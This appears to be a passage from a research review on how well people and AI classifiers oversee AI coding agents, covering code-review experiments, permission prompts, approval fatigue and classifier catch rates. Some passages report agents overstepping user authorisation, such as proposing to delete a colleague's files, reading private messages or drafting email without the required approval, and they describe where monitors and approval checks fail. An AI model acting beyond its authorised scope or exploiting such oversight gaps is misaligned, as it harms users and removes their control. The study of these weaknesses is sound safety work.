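Even if the app builder displayed the access rules, the owner would not be able to understand them. A database rule whose only condition is the word "true" can let everyone in, but an owner could easily think it means the protection is on. The remedy is to have someone who can read the rule review it, or to translate it into a question the owner can answer, such as whether strangers should be able to see customers' phone numbers.

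Flaws that consist of something missing, such as an absent permission check, are particularly hard to see. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed answer keys with planted defects and caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The experimenters' explanation, that a reviewer can only question what they can name, would apply to people too. A list of required protections gives reviewers those names, so they can ask about each protection instead of searching for something absent.

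Some reviewers have both the evidence and the knowledge and still miss the flaw. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and the marks were correct until the last block, where the robot missed five. This group found an average of 3.3 of those five, while the students working alone found 4.2. Both groups had moved their viewing window over almost the entire surface of the boards, so the difference probably lay in how attentively they looked. A log showing that a reviewer opened every file and scrolled to the end would be equally weak evidence of attention.

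General instruction about AI may not be enough to restore that attention. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy were still 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when an AI model gave them incorrect recommendations. Planted test items are more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search for rare letters and gave feedback after each one. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target had appeared in the test items. Planting open tables would therefore probably help reviewers spot open tables, but not a login that ignores the password.

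An organisation can find out why its reviewers miss flaws by giving them an output with a known flaw. If a reviewer misses it in normal work but finds it when told it is there, the problem is attention. If they find it only after someone opens the right screen, the evidence was hidden. If they look at the faulty rule and see nothing wrong, they lack the knowledge to interpret it.

### How a review can make things worse

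A review that catches nothing wastes the reviewer's time, and it does more damage if other people rely on it. Suppose an automated scan would catch half of the 100 flaws in the example, and the rushed programmer would catch 30% of the rest. Together they would let 35 flaws through. If the team drops the scan because a person now reviews everything, the programmer catches 30 flaws and 70 get through, which is 20 more than with the scan alone.

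People put in less effort when they know that somebody else is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people monitored the automation of a simulated chemical plant. People in pairs checked so much less that the two together did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

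Confidence in a review can do similar damage even if nobody drops a check. The programmer's approval reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to 8%. If the owner takes the approval as a guarantee and puts twice as much customer data into the app, the expected data loss rises by about 60%. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites evidence of misplaced confidence in AI-assisted code. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

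Organisations can deceive themselves in the same way. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken that control in practice, and warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that anyone could have detected or stopped the harm. Reviewers may also get worse over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems weakens the critical thinking and the grasp of the situation that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on coding agents is self-reported by developers, but it gives a reason to measure a catch rate more than once.

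### What a second reviewer adds

If reviewers' mistakes are independent and each reviewer catches 70% of flaws, two would together catch 91%, because the second would miss only 30% of the 30% that the first missed. Cymek gives this calculation and notes that a third reviewer would raise the total to 97.3%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two AI models that judge the same claims, and it holds equally for people. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both of them miss this share:

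m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, both miss the same flaw 9% of the time when their misses are independent and 19.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of one, the figure is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If the practice owner asked three friends to try out the site, all of them would approve the open table for the same reason the owner did.

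Reviewers who work separately don't necessarily fail independently. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone. Contact between reviewers can make shared failures more common. In 58 sampled cases from a medical trial, an AI model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

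Reviewers in some groups raise mostly different issues. According to *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), one peer reviewer of a scientific paper raises about 20% of the issues that all its reviewers raise together, two raise 35% and three raise 48%. Not all of those issues are valid, so these figures measure the variety of the reviews more than their accuracy. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that when three AI reviewers assessed the same paper, their criticisms overlapped so much that the second and third often added little.

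Choosing a different kind of reviewer helps only if that reviewer is also good at the task. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that share also depends on how often each model errs by itself.

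### Is a weak check better than none?

Defenders of user review can reply that even a poor reviewer catches something. Cymek's own experiments support them. In one, people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or in pairs where the second person saw the first one's marks. In the final block, pairs found an average of 6.1 of the nine targets, while people working alone found 3.2. The pairs raised more false alarms but still clearly did better, in a task where both members could see the targets and knew what to look for.

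A weak check is worth having if its catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate, somebody repairs or withholds what it rejects, and nobody else becomes less careful because of it. It must also save more by stopping flaws than it loses in blocked sound work and review time. Suppose a missed flaw costs €2,000, a needless rejection €300 and an hour of review €60. The rushed programmer's 30 catches save €60,000, while the 90 needless rejections and 50 hours of review cost €30,000, so the check is worth having. The layperson's 20 catches save €40,000, but the needless rejections and review time cost €60,000. If missed flaws were expensive enough for the layperson's review to save money, rejecting everything would save more.

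These conditions apply to each kind of flaw separately, because a person's review can be useful for some kinds but not others. Trying a wrong password takes the practice owner a minute, almost never leads to the rejection of a sound site, and reveals a login that doesn't check passwords. The owner should do this test but not record it as a security review, because the customer table may still be unprotected.

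## Can people recognise insecure code written by an assistant?

The practice owner can test the login with a wrong password but can't read the code behind it, so they might ask a friend who programs to review it. Rules that require a programmer to review AI-written code assume that the programmer would notice a security flaw. Researchers tested this assumption before AI assistants became common by planting flaws in code and counting how many reviewers found them.

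### How programmers do with planted flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience, and the instructions did not mention security. Eighty reviewers received a version with an SQL injection flaw, one of the best-known flaws in web software. The program put whatever a user entered as an employee number directly into a database command, so a user could enter database code that changed what the command did. The other 66 received a version that accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and the same kind of check prevents them.

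| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw unprompted | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

If one change in ten contained the SQL injection, and reviewers with this catch rate never rejected a sound change, 3.7% of the approved changes would still contain it. For the unchecked quantity, the figure would be 8.1%, only slightly below the 10% without review.

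When warned that the code contained a vulnerability, but not told what kind, nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it. These reviewers knew enough to find the flaw but had been looking for other problems, such as poor programming style. Of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked quantity, only seven found it after the warning. Many of the others later blamed inattention, but they had just missed the flaw while looking for a vulnerability, so a lack of knowledge seems the better explanation for most of them.

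The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, a mishandled special case, which about half of the reviewers found. Those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, and some reviewers mistook the bug for the vulnerability. At work, a reviewer who made that mistake would send the code back, and the programmer would fix the bug and leave the security flaw in place.

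Years of professional experience didn't predict success either. When Braz and colleagues analysed all the factors together, reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Security courses made no clear difference in that analysis, although in a simpler comparison, reviewers who had taken them were more likely to find the SQL injection.

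Reminding reviewers to focus on security can help a great deal. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants code with a weak cryptographic method and an error message that revealed sensitive information. Participants asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect these flaws than those who were not. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code and its flaws. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make reviewers competent by giving them a checklist. But both flaws were visible in the code, so a checklist might still help reviewers notice absent protections, such as a permission check.

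All participants in these two experiments received flawed code, so the results measure how often reviewers caught real flaws but not how often they raised false alarms. Some of the gain from a security instruction could therefore come from reviewers objecting to more code in general. An older experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite as evidence that security reviews are not very effective, gives some reason to suspect this. In that experiment, 30 hired web developers reviewed a small application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist.

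Reviewers at work may well catch fewer flaws than these volunteers did. The planted flaws were in short pieces of code that contained everything needed to detect them, while a flaw in a real application can depend on several files or on settings elsewhere. Reviewers also seldom mention security. In the Chromium browser project, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to research that Braz and colleagues cite.

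### When an assistant writes the code

People who program with an AI assistant have to review its code as they work, and they usually care more about finishing the task than finding faults in the code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) studied people in this position in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students, and all could search the web. For four of the five tasks, the table gives the share of participants whose solutions were fully secure.

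| Task | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its origin | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

In the fifth task, which was to write a number with commas in the programming language C, security differed little between the groups.

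The table shows large gaps, but 21% of the group without the assistant is only three people. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for differences in background, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eighteen. When they analysed each task separately in the same way and corrected for multiple tests, they found no significant effect. Some simpler comparisons were significant. For example, 36% of the assisted participants left SQL injection vulnerabilities in their database code, compared with 7% of the others. The experiment therefore gives reasonable but not strong evidence that this early assistant made code less secure.

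The participants' confidence is better evidence about how well they could review code. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Within the assisted group, those who trusted the assistant less tended to do better. In the folder task, participants with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure ones, though only four people had a secure solution.

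Successful tests contributed to some of this misplaced confidence. One participant took a signing function from the assistant, supplied a missing component, wrote tests and handed in the code once it passed them. The function signed messages correctly but was insecure. Security knowledge may have made some participants choosier. In the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their programs, compared with 7% for those with it. There was no such difference in the message-signing task.

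OpenAI has long since replaced Codex, and studies of other assistants have given more favourable results. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 25 students and professionals in which access to GitHub Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder of two problems and made no difference to the easier one. For their own, much larger experiment, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues recruited 159 freelance developers and divided them equally between the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version and no AI. The developers had to complete a small web application in Python, including registration, login, and functions for adding and deleting a user's links.

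All the developers were asked to pay attention to security. Two researchers checked each program for five common kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. Average scores were low in every group: 1.81 out of five without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

This null result is weak evidence that Gemini makes no difference. The researchers chose a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They then excluded 21 programs that didn't work, 12 of them from the group with free Gemini. The p-value was 0.077 for the overall comparison of the groups and 0.065 for paid Gemini against no AI. After adjustment for the developers' backgrounds, users of paid Gemini scored an estimated 46% of the possible points,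 compared with 36% for developers without AI. The experiment is compatible with a modest benefit from Gemini and doesn't support the fear that assistants make code much less secure, at least for this tool and for developers who have just been told to think about security.

Any benefit from using Gemini seems to have been mainly a reduction in two of the five flaws. Among the working programs, 40% of those written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those written with Gemini. The share open to SQL injection was 21% without AI and about 10% with Gemini. But about 95% of the programs in both groups were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website gets a signed-in user's browser to send an unintended request. Only four participants reported doing anything against this attack, while 19 mentioned preventing SQL injection. As in the experiments on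 code review, people dealt best with the flaw they were most likely to have heard of.

A higher score does not prove that anyone recognised a flaw. If Gemini suggested a safe way to store passwords and the developer accepted it without reading it, the program still earned the point. A better assistant could therefore raise scores without making its users any better at reviewing its code. Participants in all three groups also overrated their work, judging its security at between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, with little difference between those who had used AI and those who hadn't.

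Programming experience made a small but significant difference. About five additional years raised the odds of earning a point by either 23% or 43% (Jost and colleagues give both figures). They suggest that experienced developers are better at checking Gemini's code, but experienced developers may simply write more secure code themselves. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it estimated one effect of experience for all three groups together. Eleven participants said their experience helped them judge Gemini's suggestions, but nobody tested their judgement.

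Security experience, by contrast, had no significant effect. Developers who reported some scored slightly lower on average than those who reported none. But the category included everything from a single course to a degree in IT security, which only three of the 159 participants had, so the result doesn't show that security knowledge is useless.

### What developers notice and what they say they notice

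Observing people at work shows more directly whether they recognise insecure code than scoring their finished programs does. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI, then observed 14 of them working on programming tasks with a Gemini agent. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, even though they had just discussed it. Only two later identified security problems that the task had not mentioned.

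One of the two developers was working on a function that lets users update their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone who changed it could edit somebody else's profile. This is close to the flaw in the physiotherapy practice's app, since requests that nobody has tampered with give the right result. The developer, who had less than two years of professional experience, saw immediately that a check was missing. More experienced participants missed the flaw.

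The case shows that a relatively junior person can catch a serious authorisation flaw, but it is weak evidence about seniority in general. Only six of the participants attempted this task, and nobody in the study had more than five years of experience. The agent also wrote new code in each session, so the six may not have been looking at the same flaw. The second successful developer found nothing by reading, but after finishing the task asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned attacks that overload a service, which the developer had not thought of.

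Surveys reach many more people, but they record only what people believe about their own reviewing. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied programming tools that predict a developer's next changes, sometimes across several files, and let the developer accept them by pressing Tab. Of 269 respondents, 81.1% said they had seen the tools suggest insecure code. Only 12.3% said they explicitly checked the security of suggestions, while 57.2% prioritised checking whether the logic worked. More than half said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean.

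The survey by Lyu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find a flaw, so it can't establish who reliably detects the risks. They nevertheless conclude that only developers with both a security background and substantial experience do. This conclusion rests largely on the 37.5% of respondents who said they had never come across leaks of sensitive data into production code (code in live use). Developers with up to three years of experience made up 60% of this group but 36% of the whole sample, while security practitioners made up 25% of the group and 33% of the sample. Lyu and colleagues infer that inexperienced developers overlook such leaks. That may be right, but junior developers may also work less often on systems where such leaks could occur.

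Many developers admit that reviewing code is hard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible. It also found that 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. The questions covered problems of every kind, so the answers don't show how many people have difficulty spotting security flaws in particular. They could also understate the difficulty, because developers who overlook a problem may never learn of it and so have no reason to call the review hard.

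The surveys suggest that many developers don't look for security flaws in AI-written code, or don't have time to. The experiments with planted flaws show that many would miss an unfamiliar flaw even if they looked.

### People who cannot program

None of these studies tested whether people who cannot program at all can recognise insecure code. Perry and colleagues deliberately excluded them by requiring participants to show that they could read a simple loop. The freelancers in the Gemini experiment had to list Python among their skills, and Bappy and colleagues observed only professional developers.

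Some papers nevertheless draw conclusions about less skilled users. Perry and colleagues warn that assistants "may provide inexperienced users a false sense of security". Bappy and colleagues suggest that the people who rely most on AI may be the least able to judge the security of its output. Fawzy and colleagues draw on published accounts of vibe coding to describe a new group of vulnerable developers who can build a product but can't debug it. All three ideas are plausible, but none of the papers tested them with people who can't program.

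The nearest evidence concerns whether beginners understand AI-written code or can tell if it works. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study in which students in a first programming course succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that required understanding such code. In another study they cite, people without programming training used AI to produce simple working programs but struggled to verify that the results were correct. Neither finding is about security, but a person who can't follow what code does will rarely be able to say what an attacker could do with it. Non-programmers who read code for security flaws therefore very likely do little better than guessing.

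It is much less clear how well non-programmers would spot security flaws when the evidence is visible outside the code, such as when a site that should require a login opens without one. An experiment could test this by giving them both secure and flawed apps, with visible evidence in only some of the flawed ones.

Vendors should not expect a general warning to help these users as much as it helped programmers. The instruction to focus on security worked so well in the 2022 experiment because many participants already knew something about the flaws and only had to think of them. Braz and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which 40 computer science students programmed password storage. No student stored the passwords securely without being asked to, while 12 of those explicitly asked for a secure solution achieved at least some protection. When an app builder tells the practice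 owner to review the code for security problems, the owner has never learned what to look for.

### Which kind of competence matters

Programming skill is necessary for reviewing code but not sufficient. Nearly four in five reviewers in the 2021 experiment missed the unchecked quantity, even though they could read the language and format. According to Perry and colleagues, an analysis of a secure programming contest found that vulnerabilities came more often from misunderstanding security concepts than from mistakes in implementing them. A programmer who misunderstands a concept when writing code will probably also misunderstand it when reviewing.

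Years of experience are a poor substitute for a test of skill. More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code in the Gemini experiment, but in the code review experiments, years of experience didn't reliably predict who would find flaws. Someone can program for 15 years without having to decide who may read which row of a database.

A self-reported background in security doesn't reliably predict whether someone will spot insecure code either. Knowledge of the particular kind of flaw and the habit of looking for it seem to matter most. The best evidence comes from the 2021 experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned reviewers to two flaws with the same cause and similar remedies. Reviewers were three times as likely to find the famous one. The effect of habit is harder to measure, but reviewers did better after a simple instruction, which shows that they often fail to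 use knowledge they have.

The practice owner's friend might therefore spot an SQL injection but not know that a Supabase table needs access rules. Before relying on the friend's approval, the owner would do well to ask whether the friend has ever checked such rules.

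## Do users stop dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

The practice owner can wait until a competent friend has time to look at the access rules. A user facing a permission prompt doesn't have that time, because the agent stops working until the user approves or refuses the action. Often the user has only the text of a command to judge the action by.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

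In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, users no longer approve each action. Instead, an AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

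The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

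If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would stop alone. The testers blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, where their help was needed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught.

If users could overrule the classifier and decided as these testers did, the system would stop only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both the classifier and the testers blocked. A warning from the classifier would probably make users more careful, so the real figure should be higher, but letting users overrule it can still let through many of the commands it catches.

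Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through many prompts may also have clicked faster from the start.

The testers' low catch rate may partly reflect the artificial task. They had no files or customers of their own to protect, and people may read more carefully when they do. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often aren't. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make.

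Anthropic doesn't report false alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, but other data allow a rough estimate. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in daily use, so if nearly all prompts are for harmless actions, their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%. If the testers' rate was also 3%, their approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees. With that false alarm rate and the catch rate from the experiment, the classifier's approval would cut the odds to about a ninth of what they were.

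Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and an AI model did the grading.

Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if they would review those changes more carefully than the testers reviewed theirs. Anthropic's earlier account conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. A developer who reviews three commands on release day may do far better than a tester on the sixtieth prompt, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

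### What users do with frequent prompts

Most prompts are for routine commands that users should approve, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are more revealing. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had rules that sound narrower, such as allowing any Python program, but an agent that can write and run Python programs can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

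Experienced users give blanket approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for mistakes that the user notices in time and can undo, but not for ones that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

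Many developers say they skim approval requests or approve them by default. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants, since the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

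Reviews of finished code, where reviewers have more time, show signs of a similar decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to software projects. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Habit could explain this, but so could improvements in the agents' code.

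If users' attention runs out, asking for approval more often can make them less safe. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not a study of real reviewers. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment show how this could happen. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a month. A system that asks rarely shows the user six of them, and the user, still attentive, blocks 17%, or about one. A system that asks about everything shows all ten, but the tired user blocks 5%, or one every two months.

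Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users mostly had to choose between constant prompts and letting an AI model decide. Sometimes users didn't know which they had. With the Claude chatbot's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking, and a technical record of the request showed that it needed no approval. Users with that setting could reasonably believe they were reviewing every action it covered.

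### Prompts that users can't interpret

Even a rested, attentive user may learn little from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. It found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few involved both problems. These counts don't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post a report when nothing goes wrong.

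In one example from the study, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for both the old and the new word. The user can also choose not to be asked about that kind of editing command in future. The script changes "hello" to "replaced" in one file, but the prompt doesn't include a plain-language description of that change.

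Short commands can be worse because they look easy to judge. A request to run a setup script may be only two words, the name of a programming language and a file name. Approving it allows everything in the file to run, including any instructions an attacker has put there. An expert could read the file first, but the practice owner would see only a routine installation step.

### Judging an action against one's own wishes

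People do better when a prompt describes an everyday action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each description gave the relevant amount, recipient or data in plain words.

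One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model allowed the actions it judged to fit the task and asked the user about the rest. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides every time | Model asks when unsure | User writes rules |
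|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who decided every time blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly not guessing. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two experiments differ in many ways, and Yan's should have been easier because more than a third of the proposed actions were unrequested and the whole session took about eleven minutes. Yan's participants also faced a different kind of question, such as whether an assistant should announce a trip in public. To answer that, users mostly need to know what they want, which they know at least as well as any specialist, whereas judging a command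 requires knowing what it does to a computer.

Claude Code's users show the same difference. They reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Many of those plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, since a user may just want a better plan, but they suggest that users read the plans and have opinions about them. Developers also care whether a request fits the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for.

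### Is it a mistake to approve a welcome surprise?

In the group that decided every time, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts this as overreach because nobody had asked for the call. But users can extend the task at any time, including by approving a request, and it's hard to see who the call would harm. Excluding the call raises the share of unrequested actions this group blocked from 59.6% to 67.6%.

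The other six actions are harder to classify. About a third of the group let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and the same number let it read private messages. Some of them may have wanted the help. But an agent that has read private messages can pass them on if it later comes across an attacker's hidden instructions, and the prompt didn't mention that risk. An approval can therefore match the user's wishes and still make unintended harm possible. It would be fairer to call an approval mistaken if the user would have refused after understanding the likely consequences. The experiment can't show how many of the approvals were mistaken in that sense.

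Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, they said how they would want an assistant to handle actions like these. In the group that wrote rules, 56 prompts concerned an unrequested action for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have given in because the assistant asked.

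In the second group, the user had the last word. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. Users knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They approved 142 (46.1%) of the 308 unrequested actions they were asked about. If the system had blocked all ten actions instead, no unrequested action would have gone ahead, but the user would have had no ride to the airport. Asking let users approve the ride, but they also approved unrequested actions, some of which they may have been happy with.

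### Why writing rules gave less protection

Rules that users wrote themselves gave the weakest protection in Yan's experiment, although such rules seem like a way to get users' wishes without exhausting them. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every time. The difference from the group with the AI model was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

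Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under an "ask" rule, the user decides at a later prompt, and users usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The experiment doesn't show why these users approved so much more than the others. Part of the difference in approval rates arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger share of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group even when the automatically blocked ones are included in the total. The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with deciding every time, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them is included.

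Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, given how broad the categories were. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. The exception was private information, which none of the necessary actions needed. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", but they couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block no necessary actions, and the interface didn't show them which actions each rule would cover.

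### When the user's limits are missing from the request

Automated checkers have the opposite weakness to users, because they can detect a destructive command but may fail to identify whether the user wanted it. In its earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as something the user had agreed to.

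Independent researchers found a much larger problem with requests that didn't state their limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

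Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent may delete and in which part of the system, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Catch rate, original request | False alarm rate, original request | Catch rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
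| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

With the original requests, each checker blocked forbidden actions no more often than permitted ones, so its approval didn't help show whether an action was within the limits. A more capable checker model didn't reliably help, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would have had the same difficulty, but the user who made the request would not have, provided the approval prompt made clear whose files the agent was about to delete.

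These figures are consistent with the 89% from Anthropic's experiment, which used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted. But they show that a checker's catch rate for one kind of harm is a poor predictor of its catch rate for another. The sample was small, with only 24 forbidden actions for Claude Code.

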